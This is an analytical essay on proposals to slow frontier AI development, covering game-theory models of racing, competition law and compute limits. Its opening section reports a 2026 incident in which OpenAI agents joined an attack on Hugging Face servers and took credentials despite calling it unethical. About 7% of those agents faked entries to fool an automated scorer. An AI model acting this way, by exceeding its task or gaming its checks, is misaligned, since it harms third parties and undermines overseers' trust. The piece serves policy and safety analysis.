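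Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task or unethical, and then joined in. One held back until another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. METR looked at 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours before the attack. More than 90% of them quickly took part. A few agents refused, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

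The harm was limited. The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained login credentials and a small amount of private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its products or its customers' data. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to law enforcement before OpenAI realised that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI's slow response supports the case for pacing better than the hacking does. In late May, one of its teams noticed agents leaving messages and getting online. When the same activity caused an outage in early July, the people running the response didn't understand what was happening, and testing resumed within days. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI admits it should have acted sooner on early signals. Its staff were already struggling to keep up with what their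 models were doing, as the first step of the argument claims.

Accelerationists can reply that OpenAI needed better security, not slower development. It had run the test without many of the safeguards it uses in its products. In later experiments, the standard ChatGPT setup made the model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in some cases. OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. But OpenAI didn't think better security was enough. It paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful behaviour, on its latest models intended for release. In late August its largest planned run was still on hold.

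The agents in this incident were cheating on a test, which isn't evidence that they wanted freedom or power. About 7% of the agents whose records METR examined had faked some entries, and wherever those agents gave a reason, it was to trick the automated scorer rather than people. METR didn't investigate how training had produced this behaviour, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered and could remove confidential details from the report. There was so much material that the investigators left much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

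The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens of other cases of agents defying their developers' or users' intentions, across all the major AI companies. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. This is a guess about future models, and the damage he describes, hundreds of billions of dollars, would be far short of extinction. One of METR's investigators is more pessimistic about getting another chance to learn from a small accident, and in the subtitle of a personal post, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

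### What the letters and essays ask for

Calls to slow AI down differ in what they would stop, and some would not stop anything yet. The table compares the two best-known public appeals with the AI company employees' statement of July 2026, "Pacing the Frontier", and Amodei's two essays.

| Proposal | What would stop or slow | For how long | Condition for resuming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open letter, March 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | At least six months | No firm test, but labs should agree on safety protocols in the meantime |
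| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | Development of superintelligence | No end date | Broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | Nothing now | Not applicable | Not applicable; it asks for the tools to slow down later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Growth in capabilities, but not training as such | Perhaps long enough to gain a year or two | Companies have made their models safe, and outside evaluators confirm it |
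| Amodei, November 2026 | Among other things, the use of a new frontier model to improve its successor | 60 to 90 days, if his proposal becomes law | The waiting period is over |

The signers of the March 2023 letter, as reproduced by Longterm Wiki, wanted developers to build powerful AI "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". They asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't stop voluntarily. No major lab announced a pause, and no government imposed one. In April, Sam Altman said OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, so the pause might have changed the leading company's plans very little. Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Yudkowsky had refused to sign because he thought the letter asked for too little.

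A six-month pause may end before anyone has solved the problem. The October 2025 statement avoids this by setting conditions instead of a date. More than 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates and the two most cited scientists of all time, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. But the short text doesn't specify who would decide that scientists had reached a consensus, or how a developer could tell in advance whether a training run would produce superintelligence. These gaps would matter more in a law than they do in a declaration of principle.

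The employees asked for much less. "Pacing the Frontier" asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for slowing automated AI development. Nobody would have to slow down until someone decided to use those tools. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signers he had talked to wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself.

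The statement came out a week after OpenAI's disclosure with 1,224 signatures, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 by early August. In one early tally, about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3% at OpenAI and 2% at Google and its DeepMind lab. These shares are small, but the signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies.

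The signers had very different views. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might urgently want a coordinated slowdown or even an indefinite ban. A colleague who posts as viemccoy opposed stopping and promised to fight any pause that became permanent. Geoff Penington, also at OpenAI, used to wish big improvements in training were easier to find, but said "right now I kind of wish it was harder". Their agreement shows that many people inside the labs are worried about the speed of AI research, but they might still disagree on when to slow down, which is the harder decision.

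### Why Amodei changed his mind

In January 2026 Amodei still considered a slowdown essentially impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed down, according to Puel's *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l'IA (texte intégral)* (2026). In June his company, Anthropic, called for a global agreement to pause or at least slow the development of new frontier models, as SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports. By September Amodei had two new reasons to slow down. He thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and he thought the Hugging Face incident could have happened at any frontier company.

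His plan has three steps. Companies would first admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for its rivals.

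Amodei still thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models at the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way. He writes that trying to fix their alignment problems was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models do cheat, deceive and hack, so researchers can study those failures directly. He calls these models an "almost endless gold mine of insight".

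He is persuasive about technical research, since nobody could have studied a swarm of agents like OpenAI's in 2023, but less persuasive about the other work a pause might have allowed. Governments could have used the time to train inspectors, pass laws and negotiate with each other, none of which requires a model that can hack. Two of the three steps in his own plan are work of this kind, and they might be further along if governments had started in 2023.

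Amodei's reasoning also implies that, if better models always teach researchers more, there is always a reason to build one more before slowing down. He therefore needs to know roughly when the next model will be too dangerous to learn from safely, and the July incident suggests that a company may find this out late.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. It has five principles:

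1. Requirements for companies to assess the risks of their models.
2. Testing and auditing.
3. Embedded evaluators.
4. Speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement.
5. Pacing the frontier of AI.

Amodei rejects a full stop as neither feasible nor desirable, but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. As Parekh points out, the waiting period he proposes for the speed limit, 60 to 90 days, is several times longer than the 14 days Anthropic has adopted. Anthropic's other voluntary step is to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei thinks a year or two would make a large difference to safety, so Anthropic's voluntary steps are a small part of what he thinks the world needs.

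### Self-interest and hype

Michael Burry mainly charges that a slowdown would protect the leading AI companies from rivals that are catching up. Dave Karpf, a critic of technology companies, provides some of the best evidence for this charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), he notes that Anthropic was ahead in the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to go public, while boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Karpf believes that Amodei is sincere but puts his commercial ambitions first: "He is not worried enough to delay going public."

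Self-interest does not seem to explain every position on slowing AI down. If it did, the leading companies would support a slower pace and the companies behind them would oppose it. Zuckerberg fits this pattern, since Meta is behind and he argued that the market would take care of safety. But Meta's chief scientist signed the employees' statement, and Musk, whose AI company is also behind, responded favourably to Amodei's essay. Anthropic's six-week delay is also hard to explain by self-interest, because it applies only to Anthropic and gives its competitors time to catch up. However, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced the delay, so caution may be good for business.

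The charge of self-interest is more useful for judging particular proposals than for judging whether AI is dangerous. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already does, which would impose new costs mainly on its competitors. That is a reason to examine the details of the rules closely, but not to reject them outright. A law requiring seat belts was a good one even though it would have benefited a carmaker that already fitted them.

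Burry also thinks there is nothing to slow down. According to the Chinese finance site JRJ, he argues that large language models, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT, are not artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most mental tasks. *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026) quotes him in its headline as saying "we are nowhere near reaching AGI".

Even if Burry is right about AGI, language model agents broke into Hugging Face without matching humans at most things. The incident also doesn't look like a publicity stunt, because Hugging Face had called in law enforcement before OpenAI knew what had happened. Burry's scepticism is a better objection to predictions of extinction, which depend on AI becoming far more capable than it is now. His claim that growth is slowing is harder to reconcile with METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly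 doubled in speed.

### Whether companies should set the pace

Someone can agree that AI needs to slow down without wanting Amodei to decide how. Karpf thinks Amodei's basic mistake is to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside some banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. He expects evaluators without that backing to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. He would rather see regulators such as the Federal Trade Commission enforce the law more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm they cause.

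METR's report on the Hugging Face incident partly supports his view. The investigators acknowledge that METR depends on good working relationships with AI companies. They also knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they admit that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions, and the report is unflattering to OpenAI, but they faced a pressure that bank supervisors don't, because supervisors don't need to be invited back.

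In September, Amodei asked governments to require embedded evaluators, and his November essay goes further by proposing a law. That answers much of Karpf's objection to voluntary oversight. The worry about who writes the rules remains, because the head of a leading AI company is still supplying the first draft. Legislators could address this by taking advice from people with less to gain, including those who think his proposals are much too weak.

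### "Softpedaling"

Nate Soares, one of those people, went through the employees' statement clause by clause and concluded that it was "softpedaling", in comments that thezvi reprints. The statement opens with the claim that AI could create a much better future but that this isn't guaranteed. Soares points out that experts disagree over whether the chance of AI destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he writes, the authorities would close it immediately. He also doubts that security measures and oversight would do much good once recursive self-improvement was properly under way, and would have asked for the option to stop before then.

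thezvi agrees with much of this but defends the wording, because the word "stop" would have put off many of the people who signed. That is a sensible defence of the statement as politics. It doesn't answer Soares's doubt about whether a slower pace would be enough.

How much a delay helps depends on how quickly safety research reduces the risk of disaster. Suppose the risk is 90%, as Soares's more pessimistic experts believe. If each year of research removes 30% of the remaining risk, a two-year delay cuts it to 44%, which is a large improvement but still a terrible gamble. If each year removes only 1%, the risk is still 88% after two years, and the delay has done little except postpone the disaster. Amodei thinks that people can make the risks very small with the right choices, but Yudkowsky and Soares think nobody is close to knowing how, so they want states to forbid superintelligence.

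One problem with a ban is that someone must eventually decide it is safe to lift. If safety research is as slow as the pessimists fear, that could take generations, and everyone now alive would miss any benefits of superintelligence. A ban would also need many of the tools the employees asked for, since states can't enforce a limit on AI development without a way to check compliance. Soares was glad the statement existed and called its request for those tools "pretty decent".

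## Why companies and countries keep racing: the collective action problem

In September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI publicly agreed with Amodei that AI development should slow down, as Huamani reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026). Each of them could have slowed down his own company immediately, but a company that slows down alone may only hand its lead to a less careful rival.

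The AI race is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by acting alone although all would be better off acting together. It can arise even when nobody is greedy or reckless. Two parties can cause a disaster even if both fear it and understand how it would happen.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Suppose two AI companies, A and B, each choose whether to go slowly or to race. The first to build a very powerful AI wins a prize worth 10, and the other gets nothing. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning, but a company that races alone always wins. There is no risk of an accident if both go slowly. If either races, there is a 20% chance of an accident that destroys the prize and leaves each company with a loss of 10.

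If both go slowly, each can expect 5. A company that races alone has an 80% chance of gaining 10 and a 20% chance of losing 10, for an average of 6. Its slow rival cannot gain anything and averages −2. If both race, each averages 2. In the table, A's payoff comes first.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes slowly | 5, 5 | −2, 6 |
| A races | 6, −2 | 2, 2 |

A does better by racing whether B goes slowly (6 rather than 5) or races (2 rather than −2). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would get 5 each if both went slowly. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two prisoners who can each shorten their own sentence by betraying the other.

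Now suppose that an accident costs each company 30 instead of 10, and nothing else changes.

| | B goes slowly | B races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A goes slowly | 5, 5 | −6, 2 |
| A races | 2, −6 | −2, −2 |

If B races, A still does better by racing, because the accident may happen anyway and racing at least gives A a chance at the prize. But if B goes slowly, A now does better by going slowly too. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but will each chase a passing hare if they doubt the others.

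The two games need different remedies. In the stag hunt, A should go slowly if it is more than 57% sure that B will, so trust can be enough. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would still gain by racing even if it trusted B completely, so somebody has to change the payoffs.

### Which game AI companies are in

In this example, the game becomes a stag hunt when each company would lose more than 15 from an accident, or one and a half times the prize. Extinction would easily exceed that threshold, but a cyberattack on strangers may not, because the company would bear little of the harm. People who disagree about how dangerous AI is may therefore disagree about which game the companies are playing. If A expects to lose 30 from an accident and B expects to lose 10, B will race whatever A does, and A, knowing this, will race too. A single company that expects a small enough loss can lead all the others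 to race, even if they would prefer that everyone held back.

The size of the winner's advantage also matters. In the example with the less damaging accident, the winner might get 6 and the loser 4 if customers kept using both companies' products. Racing alone would then bring only 2.8, so both companies would do better by going slowly together. Recursive self-improvement would strengthen the incentive to race if it let a small lead grow into a permanent one.

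Cheating is also less attractive when rivals can detect it. A company that secretly races gains only if its rival fails to notice in time. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the cheat gets 6 if the rival doesn't notice, but 2 if the rival notices and races too, so cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of discovery exceeds one in four.

Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, gives a more general account, listing five conditions for what he calls a structural tragedy: several independent actors, a choice that harms others, a private gain from defecting whatever the others do, a better result for all if everyone cooperates, and agreements that are hard to enforce. He proves that the private gain and the better joint result are enough to make mutual defection the only stable outcome of a single round. On an index he uses to compare several problems, the governance of transformative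 AI scores worse than climate change, nuclear weapons and bank runs.

The proof is sound, but it only applies if a company would gain by defecting whatever its rivals did, which is the point people dispute. The index depends on the author's own ratings, and he calls it a heuristic. He also argues that large groups find cooperation harder because each member bears only a small share of the harm it causes. With extinction, everyone would bear all of the harm. But with twenty racers instead of two, one company's restraint would lower the total risk much less.

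### The model in *Racing to the Precipice*

In the examples above, companies could only go slowly or race. Real developers can cut corners by degrees, and some are better at building AI than others. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a model with both features. It works like this:

1. There are *n* teams. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, with every value equally likely.
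2. Each team chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. Each team's score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the AI first.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' safety levels make no difference.
5. A team's own success is worth 1 to it and a disaster is worth 0. Another team's success is worth 1 − *e*, where *e* is the hostility between teams.

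If *e* is 0, a team doesn't mind who wins. If *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The number *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with skimping on safety. When *μ* is large, a team gains little by giving up safety.

Each team picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others do, and the result depends on what the teams know about one another:

| What the teams know | The winner's safety level (at most 1) |
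| --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *μ* ÷ (*e* × *n*) |
| Only their own capability, *x* | *x* ÷ (*e* × *n* − *e* + 1) |
| Everyone's capability | Lead over the second team ÷ *e* |

If two teams have *e* = 1 and *μ* = 1, and neither knows any capabilities, each chooses a safety level *s* of 0.5. A team that lowers its safety by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01, which adds 0.01 × *s* to its expected payoff. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, its risk of disaster also rises by 0.01, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* is 0.5, so the risk of disaster is 50%.

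If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that level. The winner's capability averages two-thirds, so its safety averages one-third and the risk is 67%. If the teams also know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety can be no higher than its lead, because the second team will give up all its precautions to win. The lead averages one-third, so the risk is again 67%.

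Suppose the two teams in a single race have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The risk of disaster is 50% if neither team knows either capability, 55% if each knows just its own, and 70% if both know that the gap is only 0.3. The stronger team wins in all three cases.

Putting other values into the paper's formulas shows what drives the risk:

| Teams | Hostility *e* | Importance of skill *μ* | No knowledge | Own capability only | All capabilities |
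| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 1 | 0% | 39% | 10% |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

More teams generally mean more risk. An exception can occur when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because weak teams take the greatest risks and are less likely to win against many rivals. This exception isn't very important, since with hostility at 0.5, five teams become safer than two only once the risk has already fallen to about 5%.

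Less hostility always lowers the risk or leaves it at zero. Complete ignorance is the safest state in every row, because a team that doesn't know it is behind has no reason to gamble. Armstrong and his co-authors describe this as a case where knowledge is hazardous. But companies already know a good deal about their own models, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. It shows that publishing everyone's capabilities lowers the risk when hostility is low and can raise it when hostility is high.

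This is relevant to proposals for more openness between AI companies. The model covers only information about capability, such as benchmark scores. It leaves out information about safety because the teams can't make agreements and so have nothing to check. It therefore gives no reason to oppose evaluators who confirm that a rival has kept a promise.

The percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes a single race with one winner. It also assumes that a team at maximum hostility considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Few company heads would say that about another company, though some officials might come close to saying it about another country.

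### Whether racing serves the country that races

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that racing, which governments often describe as a sad necessity, is a mistake even for a purely selfish country. They start with the case for racing, which assumes that AGI is feasible soon, that it would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage (enough power to dominate everyone else), and that some rival is racing or soon will be. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma and then revise the payoffs three times. The table shows one country's payoffs at each stage.

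| Outcome for the country | Starting view | After counting the dangers | After doubting the prize | After adding cooperation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first revision lowers the value of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list five kinds of catastrophe that a race makes more likely, including preventive war and a gradual loss of human influence as people hand over more decisions to AI. Solving alignment would remove only one of the five, an AI takeover. They add that if a race doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next replaces it.

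These dangers are serious, but they don't change the incentive to race. A country still does better by racing alone than by sharing in mutual restraint (4 against 3), and better by racing against a rival that races than by being left behind (1 against 0). It can therefore be convinced that a race would be terrible and still have a reason to join it.

The second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner may not gain decisive power. Dominance might require being many steps ahead, and rivals can steal models, copy them or sabotage data centres. The paper rates AI companies' security against theft at level two or three on a five-level scale. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only in the strict sense, because racing is now as good as restraint if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. A country with any doubts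 about its rival would therefore still race.

The last revision matters most because it raises the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5, which would turn the game into a stag hunt even if racing alone were still worth 4. The value rises because countries that cooperate could share safety research, agree on rules and reduce the danger of war. This is plausible, but it partly assumes what needs to be shown, since countries get the 5 only if cooperation works. The paper also says that only the order of the numbers matters. The order is enough to identify a stag hunt, but not to work out how much trust a government needs before it holds back.

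Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race. They reply that no country is certain to race, that racing makes the rival more likely to do so, and that deterrence and agreements can change the rival's mind. They could also have argued that going slowly is sometimes better even against a rival that is certain to race. In the stag hunt with companies A and B, a second racer left the chance of an accident at 20%. If it raised that chance above about 31%, A would do better to go slowly against such a rival.

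One form of deterrence they discuss is a standing threat to sabotage any project that gets too close to superintelligence. They think this might work, but only temporarily, because better algorithms would eventually make huge data centres unnecessary. The threat could also lead to missile strikes if data centres became too secure to hack. They are much more confident about cooperation.

### Losing the race, starting a war, losing control

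Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) update the argument in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. They argue that a country that races may lose, provoke a war, or build an AI that nobody controls. In the third case, every country loses, including the apparent winner.

The danger of war comes largely from uncertainty. Governments can count missiles, but AI capability is harder to measure, so two countries could each believe they would win. They could also fear that the balance of power was about to shift permanently. Taiwan, already a possible cause of war between China and the United States, makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. There are also reasons to doubt that countries would go to war over AI. Leaders may consider superintelligence too much like science fiction to fight over, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently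 harmless research.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". An official who thinks that way might accept a risk of more than 10% of losing control of AI rather than fall behind. In the Armstrong model, this attitude corresponds to hostility close to 1, which produces the high risks in the first two rows of the risk table.

The paper proposes that countries share safety research, even with rivals. A country can do this without trusting the other side, because no country wants another to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States similarly told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons.

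The Armstrong model suggests that sharing safety research could greatly reduce the risk. If shared research halved the amount of speed that a team gives up for safety, the effect would be the same as doubling *μ*. With two hostile teams, the risk would fall from 67% to 33% or 42%, depending on what they knew about each other. But methods for making an AI do what people want also tend to make it more useful, so a country may worry that sharing them would help its rival catch up.

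### The case for a clear leader

The best reply to all this also comes from the Armstrong model, in which one team far ahead is much safer than a close pack when everyone's capability is known. The leader's safety level is then its lead divided by hostility. With hostility at 1, a lead of 0.1 gives a safety level of only 10%, while a lead of 0.8 gives 80%. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this case for the United States in 2024, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", since the leader could use part of its lead to work on alignment at the critical moment. Decker similarly argues that companies need a lead and some market power to be cautious.

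This argument is right but incomplete. It is a good reason not to slow down only the most careful developer, but in the model teams get their leads by luck, when in reality they have to compete for them. If every team decides that safety requires a large lead, they will race each other to get one.

A leader must also choose to use its lead to improve safety. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would, and they point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to let the United States reach superintelligence first and then accept American terms. A lead is also hard to hold if rivals can steal or copy the leader's AI systems. In the model, reducing hostility is an easier way to make the leader safer, because halving hostility helps as much as doubling the lead.

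### Competition law

*Racing to the Precipice* recommends that teams merge, build trust and agree on common aims. Companies that follow this advice may violate the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, which forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts usually weigh the benefits of an agreement between competitors against its harms, but they condemn some kinds, such as agreements to limit output, without hearing any justification.

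*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) explains that a joint pause could break US antitrust law, because the companies would be agreeing not to develop or release products. Even if a court agreed to consider safety as a defence, it might not help much. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that competition on price would endanger the public. The court rejected this argument as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

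The legal risk depends on the design. Felstead discusses a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and other developers stop work on similar models. If each company decides for itself, there is no agreement and little legal risk, but also little reason to expect anyone to stop. If each signs a separate contract with the same auditor, the scheme is easier to defend. A formal pact between the companies would be the most dependable version but also the hardest to defend in court, because a plaintiff would use the commitments, notification, checks and penalties that make it safe for a company to hold back to prove an illegal agreement.

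Six days after Amodei's September essay, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of paying subscribers across the country. According to Huamani, they argue that an agreed slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable, and that the companies made this agreement largely in public on 12 September, when the other companies' leaders endorsed the essay. They don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Public endorsements of an essay seem weak evidence of a binding deal, but successful plaintiffs in such a case can collect three times their losses, so even a weak claim gives a company's lawyers reason to worry.

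Amodei had asked the government to mediate talks between the companies, or at least to make them possible, but the response was cool. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" when companies ask for both new regulations and an exemption from competition law (Godoy, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, 2026). He stressed that this was his personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. According to a Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the administration sees the request as an attempt to keep competitors out of the market. On the other side of politics, Hanley and Rao call the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026).

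Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, because incumbents would benefit greatly from rules that burden newcomers combined with an exemption that lets incumbents coordinate. But this is a stronger argument against a general exemption than against a narrow one.

It isn't clear that companies need a general antitrust exemption to coordinate on AI safety. Evan Miller, a competition lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves them more room than the debate suggests. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of contributors whether an exemption is needed, and one of the options was that it isn't.

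Uncertainty about the law already seems to be hindering joint safety testing. The International Center for Law & Economics mentions a 2025 joint safety evaluation by OpenAI and Anthropic that covered only already released models. It suggests that competition law may hinder companies from jointly testing unreleased models, for which a warning would be most useful.

The same companies do cooperate when their interests coincide. In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported that they were sharing information through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, to catch rivals who train their models on the answers of American ones. This cooperation doesn't require any company to give up a lead, so it is weak evidence that they could agree on a pause.

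Authorities could remove much of the legal risk. An article in Lawfare proposes that Congress protect safety cooperation as it already protects companies that share information about cyberattacks. Felstead prefers a statute requiring developers to stop when a model passes stated danger thresholds, though he thinks such a law is unlikely soon. Companies obeying it wouldn't be conspiring, and because it would bind all American companies at once, it would also deal with the prisoner's dilemma between them. It would do nothing about companies abroad.

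### What companies did after asking for a slower pace

Anthropic's June call for a pause was conditional. Co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same (Quartz, 2026). "Expect" makes this a prediction rather than a promise, but the statement fits a stag hunt, in which each player prefers restraint if it can be sure of the others.

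OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face incident. At the end of July, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow down with White House officials, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In early September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called racing "at all costs" absurd, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). But OpenAI did not stop introducing new models. By October it had published safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra, which Rendall and colleagues cite as evidence that frontier models can often tell when someone is testing them.

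*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), estimates that investment in computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year for a decade, and the computing power behind the largest training runs about four times a year. Anthropic's computing deals suggest that it expects this growth to continue. Such deals also make it harder to slow down later, because a company has to pay for the chips whether or not it trains a new model on them. Investors' expectations add to the difficulty, since about 40% of the American stock market now depends on hopes for AI, according to an estimate in Axios.

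None of this proves that the calls were insincere. A company that would gladly stop if its rivals did, but not otherwise, would behave this way, and so would one that only wanted good publicity. To tell them apart, it helps to look at what companies give up with no guarantee of anything in return. For example, Anthropic's six-week training delay was a real but small sacrifice, since the largest training runs grow by about 17% in that time on the trend Genewein and colleagues describe.

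### What would change the game

Companies and countries deal with each other repeatedly, so cheating now can lose them cooperation later. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company that cheats gains 1 in the first round (6 instead of 5). If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the company loses 3 in each of them (2 instead of 5). Restraint is worthwhile if the company values the next round at least a quarter as much as the present one. If the rival takes two rounds to notice, the company must value the next round at least half as much. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when cheating is detected quickly, which is why so many proposals depend on methods of checking compliance.

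The prospect of future rounds encourages cooperation much less near the end of a race. If each round is one generation of models, companies may cooperate for years because they expect another round. Once a company believes the next model will decide the race, it loses that reason to cooperate. Rules agreed early are therefore easier to keep than rules left until recursive self-improvement is close, although the danger seems less urgent early on.

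Conditional promises help most in a stag hunt. If A and B each commit to going slowly only if the other does, neither risks falling behind by slowing down alone. The commitments have to be binding and checkable to be more than statements of good intentions, and for companies they also have to be legal.

Penalties work in the prisoner's dilemma too. In the example, a fine of more than 1 for racing makes mutual restraint better than cheating and turns the game into a stag hunt. A fine of more than 4 makes restraint the best choice whatever the rival does. If inspectors catch only half of the cheats, the fines must double. A national government can impose fines like these on companies. No one can do the same to the United States or China, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum admit that few concrete proposals exist for enforcing an agreement between such countries, beyond severe economic sanctions.

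Sharing the gains may be the least demanding method. If the winner in the first example had to give the loser just over an eighth of the prize, racing alone would no longer be worthwhile. Sharing also lowers hostility, since a team has less to fear from a rival if it will benefit from that rival's success. OpenAI's 2018 charter contained a version of this idea, a promise to stop competing with and start helping any careful project with similar values that came close to AGI first. Such promises are weak because the winner has to keep them after winning, and a country or company with enough power to dominate everyone else could refuse to share.

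## How a slowdown could be measured and checked

An agreement to slow AI down needs a quantity to limit and a way to catch anyone who exceeds the limit, and it is hard to get both. Inspectors can count chips without looking at a company's models, but chip counts are becoming a worse guide to what those models can do. There are better measures of capability and self-improvement, but most are visible only to people inside the company.

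### Training compute

The simplest candidate is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Suppose a developer has 10,000 chips, each able to perform 10¹⁵ operations a second. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume they reach 40% of that speed. A 90-day training run lasts about 7.8 million seconds, which gives:

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million ≈ 3 × 10²⁵ operations

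The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. This developer would pass that threshold on day 29. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set their thresholds at 10²⁶, which the same chips would take 289 days to reach. All three laws use these thresholds to decide which developers have extra duties, while a slowdown agreement would use one to cap the computation allowed for training.

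A compute ceiling has real advantages. Developers can calculate the total before they start, and the chips are physical objects that someone can count. But better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute, a gain that the research group Epoch AI calls "software efficiency". Suppose algorithms improve enough each year to cut the compute needed to a third:

| Years after the limit is set | Operations needed for the same capability | Chips needed for a 90-day run |
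| --- | --- | --- |
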